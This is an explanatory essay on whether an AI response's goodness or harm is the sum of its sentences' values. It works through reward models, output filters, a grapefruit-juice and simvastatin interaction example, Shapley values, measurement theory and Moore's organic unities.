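# Is the Goodness or Harmfulness of an AI Response the Sum of Its Parts?

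## What would it mean for a response's value to be the sum of its parts?

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a request. Developers score many of these replies, partly to train the model, since training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, and partly to stop harmful replies before a user sees them. A person or a program can score the reply as a whole, or split it into sentences, give each sentence a number, and combine the numbers. Developers use both methods, and the two can produce conflicting scores for the same text. For example, two pieces of advice may each be sensible but dangerous to follow together, and a reply may be safe even though it contains one alarming sentence.

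Whether the piecewise score can replace the score for the whole response depends on whether value is additive, in a sense that needs careful definition.

### Additivity

A *response* is the complete text that an AI system returns to one request. A *segment* is a stretch of that text, such as a sentence or a paragraph. The smallest segment is usually a token, the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step. A *value function*, V, assigns any text a number for how good or harmful it is, positive for good and negative for harmful. The numbers might come from human raters, another model or a moral theory.

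V is *additive* if, for every response R with segments s₁ to sₙ,

V(R) = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + ... + v(sₙ)

where each v(s) is a fixed number that stays the same whatever surrounds the segment. A fixed amount of this kind is a *context-free contribution*. A segment's *context-dependent contribution* is the amount it adds given the other segments present: the value of the text with the segment, minus the value of the text without it. Almost any total can be rewritten as a sum of context-dependent amounts, so the plus signs alone commit nobody to much. The substantive claim is that the amounts are fixed.

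If a response's value is the sum of its sentences' values, the order of the sentences doesn't matter. "Switch off the power at the fuse box" and "Unscrew the light fitting" add the same amount whichever comes first, though a person who follows them in the wrong order may get a shock. Each sentence also has the same value in every reply, so "If that does not work, double the amount" counts equally after a sentence about flour and after a sentence about insulin. A repeated sentence counts twice. Deleting a sentence always changes the total by the same number, so an editor with a table of values could shorten the reply without reading the rest of it.

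Additivity is nearly right for some texts, even if it sounds implausible as a claim about text in general. In a list of ten unrelated packing tips, each tip is worth about what it would be worth alone, and a bad tip doesn't reduce the value of the others.

A sum also behaves differently from a mean as a text gets longer. Suppose that a reply consists of one sentence worth 4, and that the model then appends ten mildly useful sentences worth 0.5 each. The sum climbs from 4 to 9. The mean drops from 4 to about 0.8. An appendix to *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) makes the point with tokens: if all tokens earn the same reward, a sum puts a text of 15 tokens above a text of 5, while a mean ties them. In that work the researchers tried both rules when they trained a model to summarize news articles. The mean came out ahead, but barely, at 43.09 against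 42.86 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. (A mean is not additive in the sense above, since each sentence's share of it shrinks whenever another sentence arrives.)

Scores for whole responses need not favour length. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracked a scoring model's output word by word through several answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer "Rome" finished highest. "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" is equally true but finished lower. Its score dipped when the extra phrase began and only partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be correct. "Rome, GA", a city in the US state of Georgia, also lost points. An additive function could fit any one of these results by giving the extra words a negative value, so testing additivity requires comparing the same words in different contexts.

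### Segments and criteria

Graders separately score both sentences and criteria. A *criterion* is one requirement that a grader checks a response against, such as accuracy or completeness. It concerns an aspect of the whole text rather than a single passage. Here, "part" means either a sentence or a criterion.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used the two together. They trained three models to score long answers to factual questions. One scored each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and another scored each sentence for false or unverifiable statements. The third, for missing information, had to score the response as a whole because an omission has no location in the text. The training reward was a weighted sum of all three scores. The choice of which units to score was partly practical,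 since annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

A score can be a sum over criteria without being a sum over segments. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), the researchers used a reward with four terms:

- a length term that rises steadily to 1 at 50 words and then stays flat
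- a term for the share of distinct words
- a bonus of 0.3 if the text contains any sentence-ending punctuation
- a penalty of 0.3 for texts under five words

Apart from a floor that keeps the total above zero, the reward is the sum of these four terms, none of which depends on whether the medical content is correct. It is not the sum of the rewards for each sentence. Two sentences with a full stop each would earn the 0.3 bonus separately, but together they earn it only once. Two 40-word sentences would earn 0.8 each for length if scored separately, but only 1 as a pair. Whether the score is the sum of its parts therefore depends on what counts as a part.

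### Two sentences about grapefruit juice and simvastatin

Consider a reply with two sentences. Sentence A recommends a glass of grapefruit juice every morning. Sentence B recommends a tablet of simvastatin, a prescription drug that lowers cholesterol, every night. Assume that the reader has high cholesterol and does what the reply says and nothing more: no call to a pharmacist, no look at the leaflet. Some illustrative values:

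| Text of the reply | V |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 4 |
| A and B | −3 |

If V were additive, the full reply would be worth 6. It is worth 9 less than that. This gap is the *interaction* between the two sentences:

V(AB) − V(A) − V(B) + V(empty) = −3 − 2 − 4 + 0 = −9

The last term corrects for the value of an empty reply, which is included in both V(A) and V(B). Subtracting both removes that baseline twice, but V(AB) contains it only once, so the formula adds it back once. The term has no effect when the baseline is 0, but some scales have no natural zero.

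Each sentence contributes 9 less when the reply already includes the other. The juice sentence adds 2 to an empty reply but −7 to one that already recommends the tablet (−3 minus 4). The tablet sentence adds 4 to an empty reply but −5 to one that already recommends the juice. It therefore makes no sense to ask which sentence "contains" the harm. G. E. Moore called a whole an organic unity if its intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a painting more beautiful.

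Medical statisticians use the same formula for trials that test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the additive interaction as the response rate with both treatments, minus the rate with each one alone, plus the rate with neither. Statisticians also use a second definition, based on ratios instead of differences, which can give a different answer. Suppose that a side effect affects 1% of patients on neither drug, 2% on the first and 3% on the second. With no additive interaction, 4% of patients on both drugs would have it. With no multiplicative interaction, 6% would. A trial that finds 6% has therefore found an interaction on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative one. Likewise, a claim that the value of a text is the sum of its parts is a claim about a particular scale, on which differences between numbers are meaningful.

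### How well the example fits the medicine

Each piece of advice is reasonable by itself. Grapefruit juice can be part of a healthy diet and supplies vitamin C and potassium, according to the FDA's *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*. The NHS's *Simvastatin* explains that the drug lowers cholesterol and helps prevent heart attacks and strokes in people with cardiovascular disease, and that patients usually take it in the evening.

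Grapefruit juice can block CYP3A4, an enzyme in the small intestine that breaks down many drugs before they reach the blood. Too much of the statin may then stay in the body, and the FDA warns that this raises the risk of liver and muscle damage that can lead to kidney failure. The official British product information, the MHRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, describes almost the same case as the example. Drinking 240 ml of juice in the morning and taking simvastatin in the evening raised exposure to the drug 1.9-fold, and drinking more than a litre a day raised it sevenfold. The document advises patients to avoid the juice during treatment. Lilja, Neuvonen and Neuvonen (2004), in *Effects of regular consumption of grapefruit juice on the pharmacokinetics of simvastatin*, gave ten healthy volunteers 200 ml of juice for three days, with the tablet taken alongside the juice on the third,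 and measured an average rise of 3.6-fold, with a range of 1.8 to 6.0 across individuals.

The NHS page gives a different reason for avoiding the juice, which is that it can stop the medicine working properly. That fits poorly with the measurements. Lilja and colleagues point out that more drug in the blood may well strengthen the cholesterol-lowering effect along with the side effects.

So the interaction is clearly negative, but −3 for the full reply is probably too low for most people. In the clinical trials that the MHRA document reports, serious muscle trouble affected about 0.03% of patients on 20 mg a day, 0.08% on 40 mg and 0.61% on 80 mg. Someone on a low dose who drinks one glass each morning probably has a higher risk than before, but still a small one. The total is more likely to fall below zero for someone who takes a high dose, drinks a lot of juice or has a genotype that raises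 the risk. Among patients with two copies of one gene variant, 15% of those on 80 mg develop muscle disease within a year.

Fenofibrate, another medicine for blood fats, and simvastatin can each damage muscle when taken alone. For the two together, the MHRA document reports "no evidence that the risk of myopathy exceeds the sum of the individual risks", as we would expect if the harms were additive. Doctors should still take care with the pair, because the combined risk is higher than the risk of either drug alone. If sentence B recommended fexofenadine, an allergy drug, the juice could reduce the amount of the drug that enters the blood, the opposite of its effect with simvastatin, and leave the allergy less well treated. No single value for sentence A would be right in all of these cases.

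### Reward models and filters

Scores of this kind have two main uses, the first of which is training. People look at two or more responses to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which reads a request and a response and returns one number. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe before modifying it. In that recipe, the gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer the first. Equal scores mean 50%, and a 2-point lead means about 88%. Since only gaps matter, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning. The interaction formula also gives the same result after such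 a shift, because it adds two values and subtracts two.

A single score for a long response doesn't show which sentences made it high or low, and Wu and colleagues note that annotators struggle to compare long texts that mix several kinds of fault. For these reasons, some researchers score the parts of a response separately. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the total reward is the sum of the segments' rewards. Yin and colleagues use the mean of the segment scores when they train the reward model and the sum when they train the language model; they think the right rule depends on the task and the data. Some researchers score both the parts and the whole. For example, the reward in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) adds a score for each sentence to scores for the correctness and format of the whole response.

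These rewards may not be additive, even though the training formula sums them. Yin and colleagues score each segment using the request and all the earlier text, so a segment's score can change with its context. In an experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues scored each new sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. The same method would give the juice sentence 2 and then the tablet sentence −5. Scoring each sentence in isolation would give them 2 and 4.

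The second use is filtering. An *output filter* is a program between the model and the user that scores text for harm and blocks it if the score crosses a cut-off. The toxicity detector that Wu and colleagues used returns a number between 0 (not toxic) and 1 (toxic), and an operator could block everything above 0.8. A filter can read the finished response or check each sentence separately. Suppose it blocks any text whose V is below zero. It would then pass each sentence of the grapefruit reply separately but block the two together. Training on isolated sentence scores would go wrong similarly. The full reply would score 6 and the tablet sentence alone only 4, so the model would learn to add the sentence about juice.

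## Can any verdict on a whole be rewritten as a sum?

The reply about grapefruit juice and simvastatin is worth −3, but its two sentences are worth 2 and 4 on their own, which sum to 6. For any text and any value function, though, it is easy to find numbers for the parts that sum to the value of the whole.

### Three ways to divide −3

Scoring each sentence by how much it changes the value of the text so far gives the juice sentence 2 and the tablet sentence −5, which add up to −3. In general, let Rᵢ be the first i segments of a response (a *prefix*), with R₀ the empty text. Then

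V(Rₙ) − V(R₀) = [V(R₁) − V(R₀)] + [V(R₂) − V(R₁)] + ... + [V(Rₙ) − V(Rₙ₋₁)]

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last values remain. This telescoping sum works for any V, even one that gives each text a random number. Prefix differences, which Wu and colleagues used for toxicity, may be a sensible way to train a model, but the fact that they add up is no evidence that value is additive.

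The differences also depend on the order of the sentences. If the tablet sentence comes first and the reader acts the same either way, the full reply is still worth −3, but the tablet sentence gets 4 and the juice sentence gets −7. The score of whichever sentence comes later includes all the harm from the interaction.

Averaging over every order removes this arbitrariness. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method to divide a group's winnings among its members. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes players lining up in a random order, where each player's value is the amount they can expect to add to the group already in line. The juice sentence gets the average of 2 and −7, which is −2.5, and the tablet sentence gets the average of −5 and 4, which is −0.5.

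| Method | Juice sentence | Tablet sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice sentence first | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Tablet sentence first | −7 | 4 | −3 |
| Average over orders (Shapley value) | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3 |

Shapley had earlier proved that only this rule satisfies a few simple postulates. Interchangeable players get equal shares (symmetry), the shares add up to the total (efficiency), and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of their shares in each (additivity). A player's share can still depend on who else is playing. In one of his examples, a left and a right glove sell together for $1, and an odd glove is worth nothing. With one owner of each kind, the right-hand glove is worth 50 cents to its owner. If a second owner joins with another right-hand glove, each right-hand glove is worth about 17 cents, and with eight such owners, each is worth about 1.4 cents.

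The shares also can't be used to predict how an edit would change the reply's value. The tablet sentence has a share of −0.5, but deleting it raises the value by 5, from −3 to 2. Deleting the juice sentence, which has a share of −2.5, raises the value by 7.

### The interaction expansion

A different kind of sum keeps each sentence at its standalone value and gives the interaction a term of its own: 2 + 4 − 9 = −3. This works for any number of sentences if every group of sentences gets a term. The term for a group is the group's value minus the terms for all the smaller groups inside it. (If the empty text has a value other than 0, that value counts as one of the terms.)

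Suppose the reply gains a sentence C: "Skip the juice if you take simvastatin." Alone, C is worth 0, because the reader takes neither product. With the juice sentence (A) it leaves the value at 2, and with the tablet sentence (B) at 4. With both, the reader takes the tablet and skips the juice, so the reply is worth 4. The expansion is

V(ABC) = 2 (A) + 4 (B) + 0 (C) − 9 (AB) + 0 (AC) + 0 (BC) + 7 (ABC) = 4

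The warning, C, has no effect unless both of the other sentences are present, so all of its value is in the three-way term. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the sentences it involves. C therefore gets a third of 7, or about 2.3, which is the largest total of the three sentences even though C is worth nothing alone.

The expansion of V has one term for each non-empty set of sentences in a reply. A ten-sentence reply therefore has 1,023 terms, the same as the number of non-empty texts an editor could make from it by deleting sentences, so the expansion can reproduce any table of values for those texts. V is additive if every term for two or more sentences is zero, which leaves ten terms. A weaker claim, that only single sentences and pairs matter, leaves 55. Either claim can be false, but the full expansion always exists.

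In *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), the philosopher Campbell Brown distinguishes "additivism", the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, from "invariabilism", the view that parts keep their value in every context. Prefix differences preserve additivism by letting the tablet sentence be worth 4 in one place and −5 in another. If the sentence is worth 4 everywhere, the reply must be worth something other than 2 + 4. Brown prefers to keep the values fixed, partly because letting them vary introduces more values than necessary.

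### Brown's argument that additivity is often trivial

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) goes further and argues that for a large class of things, it doesn't matter whether value is additive. His main example is propositions, the things that sentences state. He counts a proposition's logical consequences as its parts, so "snow is white" is part of "snow is white and grass is green". Less obviously, "snow is white or grass is green" is part of "grass is green", because the first follows from the second.

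The obvious rule for adding the values of propositions is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

Brown calls the rule v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) naive additivity. It fails when Y is X itself. "X and X" states no more than X, so the rule implies that v(X) = 2v(X), which is possible only if v(X) is zero. Since X could be anything, nothing would have any value. The rule goes wrong by counting shared parts twice. For example, "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" both imply "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that consequence twice.

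Brown's corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

The proposition "not-X or Y" is the most that Y can add to X without repeating any of X. The corrected rule permits views that naive additivity rules out. For example, Brown attributes to Kant the view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Naive additivity requires happiness to add the same amount in both cases. Moral philosophers' "contrast arguments" rely on a similar assumption. Under the corrected rule, the proposition added to "she is virtuous" differs from the one added to "she is vicious", so their values can differ.

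Brown then proves that the corrected rule places no constraint on the values of wholes. A whole, in his sense, is a proposition specific enough to settle everything that matters. Given any values for the wholes, he can work backwards to values for the parts that add up to them. The grapefruit case shows how. The reader may end up taking neither product, only the juice, only the tablet or both, with values 0, 2, 4 and −3. The smallest parts are propositions that rule out just one of these outcomes. Brown's formula for their values simplifies to

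value of ruling out an outcome = (total value of all n outcomes) / (n − 1) − value of that outcome

The four outcomes total 3, and n − 1 is also 3, so each part is worth 1 minus the value of the outcome that it excludes:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| The reader does not take neither | 1 |
| The reader does not take the juice alone | −1 |
| The reader does not take the tablet alone | −3 |
| The reader does not take both | 4 |

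"The reader takes both" rules out the other three outcomes, so its value is 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. "The reader takes only the tablet" has a value of 1 − 1 + 4 = 4. The sums for the remaining two outcomes are also correct. The harmful interaction is still there, but every outcome's value is now a sum of fixed values.

This looks like cheating, and Brown expects some readers to say so. Additivity seems to imply that the parts explain the whole, but these part values are derived from the whole. He replies that he is discussing only whether the numbers add up, and that it is implausible anyway that the parts explain the whole, since the smallest propositions contain the least information. That answers the philosophers who thought additivity and Kant's view were inconsistent. It doesn't help someone who wants to score a reply piece by piece, because nobody could find the values 1, −1, −3 and 4 without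 first scoring all four outcomes.

### Sentences, tokens and criteria

The second half of Brown's argument is about which values matter in practice. He calls a part *complete* if it can exist by itself. Redness is incomplete, since nothing can be red without being scarlet, crimson or some other shade. A bicycle pedal is complete, and so is the vocal line of a song, which a singer can perform unaccompanied. Brown thinks the values of incomplete parts don't matter in practice, because nobody ever has to choose such a part by itself. If only wholes are complete, only the values of wholes matter in practice, and additivity doesn't constrain those.

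When the parts are complete, additivity can be false, and it often is. A painter can crop a bad painting to keep a good corner, so the corner's own value matters. But if a painting is good because its two halves contrast, neither half has that contrast on its own, so the values of the halves may not add up to the value of the painting.

Sentences are usually complete in this sense. A model could send "Take a tablet of simvastatin every night" as its whole reply, and V would give that reply a value. Working backwards is then impossible, because no sentence values a and b satisfy a = 2, b = 4 and a + b = −3. Brown's method succeeds with propositions because there are as many parts as wholes, four of each in the example, whereas text has far fewer sentences than combinations of sentences.

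A single token is usually not a complete response. "Rome" can be an entire answer, but "sim", a plausible first token of "simvastatin", cannot. Nobody has to decide whether to send "sim" alone, so no independent fact about its value can contradict the score a developer gives it. If scores may change with context, the developer can choose any token scores that add up to the right totals. Fixed scores are much more restrictive. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would have the same total because they contain the same words.

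Like redness, a criterion such as accuracy can't occur alone, because any accurate reply also has some length, tone and level of detail. To check the value of accuracy, an evaluator therefore has to compare replies that differ in accuracy but match in other respects, then see whether the result holds when those other respects change.

### Separability

That comparison is the core of a condition called *separability*. Roughly, if replacing one part with another makes the whole better, it should do so whatever the other parts are. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, regards this as the real constraint behind additivity. It requires only judgements about which of two wholes is better, not numbers.

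The economist Ted Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example in which it fails. A commuter with ten gallons of gasoline would rather have a car than a bicycle, but without gasoline she would rather have the bicycle. The grapefruit reply is another example, because the juice sentence improves an empty reply but worsens one that recommends the tablet.

A reversal like the one in the grapefruit reply rules out any additive scale, because no change of scale that preserves the ranking can remove it. Many interactions are less serious and disappear when the scale changes. Bergstrom considers the function U = 1 + x + y + xy. It equals 4 when x and y are both 1, 2 when only one of them is 1 and the other is 0, and 1 when both are 0, so the interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. But U is also (1 + x)(1 + y), so its logarithm is log(1 + x) + log(1 + y), a sum with no interaction.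 Taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged, since a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

### When a ranking has an additive scale

The economist Gerard Debreu gave the first general answer in 1960, in a paper later reprinted as *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013). *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states and extends his result for wholes with at least three parts that affect the ranking. The options for each part must vary continuously, like quantities of flour, and small changes must not cause jumps in the ranking. The ranking must also order every pair of wholes and be consistent, so that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

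Under these assumptions, an additive scale exists if and only if parts that two wholes share never affect which of them is better. For example, if two replies end with the same sentence, replacing it in both with another sentence must not change which reply is better. This condition is stronger than separability for single parts because it also covers swaps of several parts at once. If a ranking meets it, the scale is fixed except for its unit and zero point, which are also the only differences between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

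The economist W. M. Gorman later showed that a weaker version of the condition is enough. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky replaced continuity with two algebraic assumptions, restricted solvability and the Archimedean axiom. Restricted solvability means that if one version of a part makes the whole better than some target and another makes it worse, some other version makes it exactly as good. The Archimedean axiom roughly rules out differences that are infinitely larger than others. Someone who thinks that no number of useful tips could make up for one lethal instruction would reject this axiom. Wakker proved that the algebraic approach covers every case that Debreu's does, and more.

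With only two parts, separability doesn't guarantee an additive scale. Bergstrom's example is U = x + y + xy², where x and y are amounts of two goods, each zero or more. More of either good is always better, so changing the amount of one never reverses the ranking of amounts of the other. The bundles (x, y) = (1, 1) and (3, 0) both score 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) both score 17. If U had an additive scale, adding these two equalities and cancelling the shared terms would show that (1, 2) and (8, 0) are equally good, but they score 7 and 8, so U has no additive scale.

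Evaluators of text face a further difficulty, since they compare a finite number of sentences and there is no smooth path from one sentence to another. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, repeats a small example from Peter Fishburn that translates easily into text. Take three opening sentences, 1, 2 and 3, and three closing sentences, a, b and c. They make nine replies, which someone ranks from worst to best:

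1a, 1b, 2a, 2b, 3a, 1c, 2c, 3b, 3c

Opening 3 beats opening 2, and opening 2 beats opening 1, whichever closing follows. The closings also keep the same order whichever opening comes before them, so this ranking passes every swap test. But 2a (opening 2 with closing a) beats 1b, 1c beats 3a, and 3b beats 2c. The three winners contain each opening and each closing once, and so do the three losers. No additive scale can fit this ranking, because it would have to give both groups the same total while scoring each winner above the loser it beat.

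Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that ruling out every such failure takes an infinite list of conditions, although a finite number is enough for wholes of any given size. Conder and Slinko study the case in which a whole is any subset of a set of elements and adding an element never makes it worse. With five or more elements, the basic independence condition no longer guarantees an additive scale. An evaluator with a particular ranking can skip the conditions and have a computer search for sentence values that fit the ranking, since each comparison is an inequality between two sums.

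### Redrawing the parts

If a ranking can't be written as a sum over one set of parts, it may still be a sum over another. Schwarz likes riding his bike and likes listening to music, but not at the same time. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus. Similarly, he suggests that on Kant's view it also matters that people get what they deserve. Schwarz thinks we should look for such a missing component whenever additivity seems to fail. He treats additivity as a rule for organizing our thinking about value, and accepts that in the worst case the only component left is the complete state of affairs.

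Brown illustrates a related proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie with numbers. Suppose a virtuous, happy person is worth 6, a virtuous, unhappy one 4, a vicious, unhappy one 2 and a vicious, happy one 0. Happiness adds 2 for the virtuous and subtracts 2 for the vicious, so it has no fixed value that can be added to the value of virtue. But if we replace happiness with getting what one deserves, and count that as 2 and virtue as 4, every total is right. This method fails if only the combination of virtue and happiness has any value, because then no pair of yes-or-no features gives the right totals.

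Redrawn parts can also be hard to score separately. An evaluator could replace the two grapefruit sentences with three aspects of the reader's health: nutrition, cholesterol and the level of the drug in the blood. Their values may well add up, at least approximately. But the drug level depends on both sentences, so the evaluator must read the whole reply to score it. The sum therefore combines scores for criteria and provides no way to score the sentences one at a time.

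A commenter on Schwarz's post raised a worry about restricted solvability. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values might form two separate groups with a gap between them, and the theorem would not apply. Schwarz agreed that the assumption could fail, but suspected that adding further possibilities could usually fill the gap.

### A swap test

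An evaluator can test for reversals with four short replies. For example, two could be about breakfast and two could recommend simvastatin. The replies in each pair are identical except that one says "Drink a glass of grapefruit juice every morning" and the other says "Drink a glass of water every morning". Raters choose the better reply in each pair, without having to score individual sentences. If they prefer juice in the breakfast reply and water in the simvastatin reply, no table of fixed sentence values can reproduce their judgements.

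Raters make mistakes and disagree, so the evaluator needs enough comparisons to tell a real reversal from chance. The choice of contexts matters more. Two replies about breakfast would reveal nothing, and a thousand random contexts might never mention a statin. The best contexts are those where an expert would expect trouble, such as other medicines, a different order of steps or a different kind of reader. One clear reversal refutes additivity for that set of replies, but a long run without one supports additivity only for contexts like those tested. Fishburn's nine replies show that even a complete set of swaps can miss a failure of additivity.

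The test can be stricter for a reward model. The gaps between its scores have meaning, so an evaluator can't replace the scores with their logarithms. If the scores are additive, replacing juice with water must change the score by the same amount in both contexts. A swap that adds 3 points in one context and 1 in the other doesn't reverse the preference, but it shows that the sentences interact.

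## Why do some philosophers deny that value adds up?

A swap test can show that raters' judgements aren't additive, but the raters might be wrong about what is valuable. The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought that non-additive judgements are often right. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that a whole can be worth far more, or far less, than the sum of its parts.

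Moore was writing about *intrinsic value*, the value something has in itself, apart from anything it leads to. Medicine usually has only *instrumental value*, because it is good as a means to health. The distinction matters for AI responses because most of the harm a reply can do comes from its effects.

### Consciousness of a beautiful object

Moore's main example is a person's consciousness of something beautiful, which he thought has great intrinsic value. He divided this state into two parts, the object and the consciousness of it. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little or no value. Consciousness can't be worth much by itself either, because being conscious of something dull is worth almost nothing. The dull object needn't be bad, so it can't be cancelling out some great value in the consciousness. So neither part accounts for the value of the whole.

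Moore judged intrinsic value by what he called the method of isolation, which asks whether a universe that contained only the thing in question would be good (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, 2005). This removes the thing's effects and surroundings from the judgement. Nobody can follow the method literally, though. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, agrees with the philosopher Noah Lemos that nothing can exist in total isolation. John's being pleased, for example, requires at least that John exist. Both recommend a milder version, in which we consider the state while ignoring its surroundings.

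Moore insisted that parts keep their value when they enter a whole, because he thought intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own properties. A vase, for example, has the same shape and glaze whether or not anyone is looking at it. He also denied that a part takes on the value of the whole, just as neither stone in a pair is itself two in number.

A worthless part can therefore be necessary for something good, just as a means can. Moore distinguished a part from a means by asking what would be left without each. If a patient could recover without the medicine, the recovery would be worth just as much. But without the painting, nobody could look at it, so the good thing itself would no longer exist.

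### Cruelty, punishment and the shape of a life

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, Moore imagined a universe that consisted solely of minds absorbed in cruelty and judged it far worse than no universe at all. He argued that we condemn more than the victims' pain, because greater delight in the same amount of pain makes things worse, and the delight seems equally odious when the pain is imaginary. The first reason is in effect a swap test, since the added pleasure that would improve a walk in the hills makes watching a beating worse. Heathwood points out that if value is the sum of pleasures and pains, then once a person is suffering, it would apparently be better if somebody enjoyed the sight.

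Moore thought deserved punishment combines two evils, wickedness and pain. He thought wickedness with punishment can be less bad than wickedness alone, even if the punishment deters nobody, provided the pain isn't too intense. Suppose the wickedness is worth −10 and the pain −4. They sum to −14, but for Moore the whole might be worth −8. He saw no reason to think such a whole could ever have positive value.

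Many people reject the idea that suffering can improve matters in this way, but a weaker judgement is easier to accept. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore’s Value Invariabilism vs Dancy’s Variabilism*, notes that we judge a punishment differently once we learn that the person was innocent. The crime and the prisoner's pain may be exactly as we thought, so the difference seems to come from how the two are related.

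The philosopher Franz Brentano had discussed wholes of this kind before Moore did, and Roderick Chisholm later developed Brentano's ideas. One of these is that a change from bad to good is better than the same change in reverse. Five days worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to the same total as five days worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but most people would choose the first series. Chisholm also thought variety matters. Looking at a certain painting may be slightly better than listening to a certain piece of music, but someone who is already going to see an exact copy of the painting would do better to hear the music.

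Critics reply that improvement and variety have good effects. Heathwood mentions boredom, since a repetitive life is usually boring. If boredom has already lowered the value of the later days, the sum includes that loss, and it is less clear that repetition makes the life worse than the sum implies. This reply is weaker in the case of cruelty, because Moore set aside the effects from the start.

### Do the parts change, or does the whole add something?

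In Zimmerman's example, John is pleased at Mary's pain. Suppose this state is worth −10 in total, John's pleasure is worth 5, and the other parts are worth 0. Moore would say that the state has a further value of −15 "as a whole", which belongs to none of its parts. In general, if two parts are worth a and b, the total is a + b + c, where c is the extra value of the combination. For the grapefruit reply, c is the interaction of −9.

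Thomas Hurka, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on Moore, contrasts this "holistic" reading with a "variability" reading, in which the parts themselves change value inside the whole. On the variability reading, John's pleasure, which would be worth 5 elsewhere, is worth −10 here.

| Reading | John's pleasure | Other parts | Extra value of the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic (Moore) | 5 | 0 | −15 | −10 |
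| Variability | −10 | 0 | none | −10 |

Hurka found that the two readings can always give the same totals, because the second can assign to one of the parts any extra value that the first assigns to the whole. Judgments about the value of a whole therefore can't settle which reading is right. Prefix differences use the same freedom to place value in a part when they assign all 9 points of harm to whichever grapefruit sentence comes second.

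The two readings do recommend different attitudes. If deserved pain becomes good, simple joy would be the right response to it. Hurka thinks a better response combines satisfaction that justice is being done with sorrow at the pain. That sorrow makes sense only if the pain is still bad, which favours Moore's reading. Malicious pleasure counts against Moore's reading, which implies that John's pleasure includes something good, outweighed by something worse. Zimmerman, who accepts neither reading, can't find anything in John's enjoyment to celebrate.

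In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) defends the variability reading by appealing to a link between values and reasons. Roughly, if we have reason to protect something for what it contributes to a whole, it should have some value in that whole. On Moore's reading, a patch of paint can be worthless even though the picture would be ruined without it, so we have a strong reason to protect something with no value. Moore's defenders can answer that the reason comes from the picture's value, and Moore said that a thing may be much more desirable in some circumstances than in others without having more intrinsic value. Brown goes further and argues that fixed values, rather than variable ones, preserve the link between values and reasons.

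The variability reading also raises the question of which part changes value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* asks why John's pleasure should become bad because of Mary's pain, rather than Mary's pain becoming worse because John enjoys it. Moore doesn't have to choose, because he assigns the badness to the combination. If parts do change value, the method of isolation also becomes much less useful, since a thing's value on its own may differ from its value as part of a whole.

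Brown's complaint that variable values are needlessly numerous is less convincing. Fletcher considers a man, A, who takes pleasure in the belief that B admires him. On Moore's approach the pleasure is always worth 5, and B's actual attitude has a fixed value too:

| B's attitude to A | Value of A's pleasure | Value of B's attitude | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | 5 | 5 | 20 |
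| Indifference | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Loathing | 5 | −5 | −10 |

Moore gives the pleasure one value instead of three, but he needs a separate judgement about each of the three wholes. Fletcher concludes that neither view is simpler. He thinks Dancy may have a slight advantage, because people seem to be judging the same pleasure differently in the three cases, and Moore has to say they are really judging different things.

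### Could the sum have left something out?

Zimmerman doubts that Moore's examples show that addition fails. The sum may have left out a part. If the whole is worth −10 and the known parts are worth 5, there may be another part worth −15. Mary's pain is an obvious candidate, but John could be mistaken in thinking she is in pain. Another candidate is the fact that John's emotion is inappropriate. W. D. Ross, a contemporary of Moore's, had already objected to a related move because he thought the fact that the parts are related in a certain way can't fairly count as one more part. Zimmerman replies that this is plausible for physical objects but less clear for states, because an instance of a relation might be part of a state.

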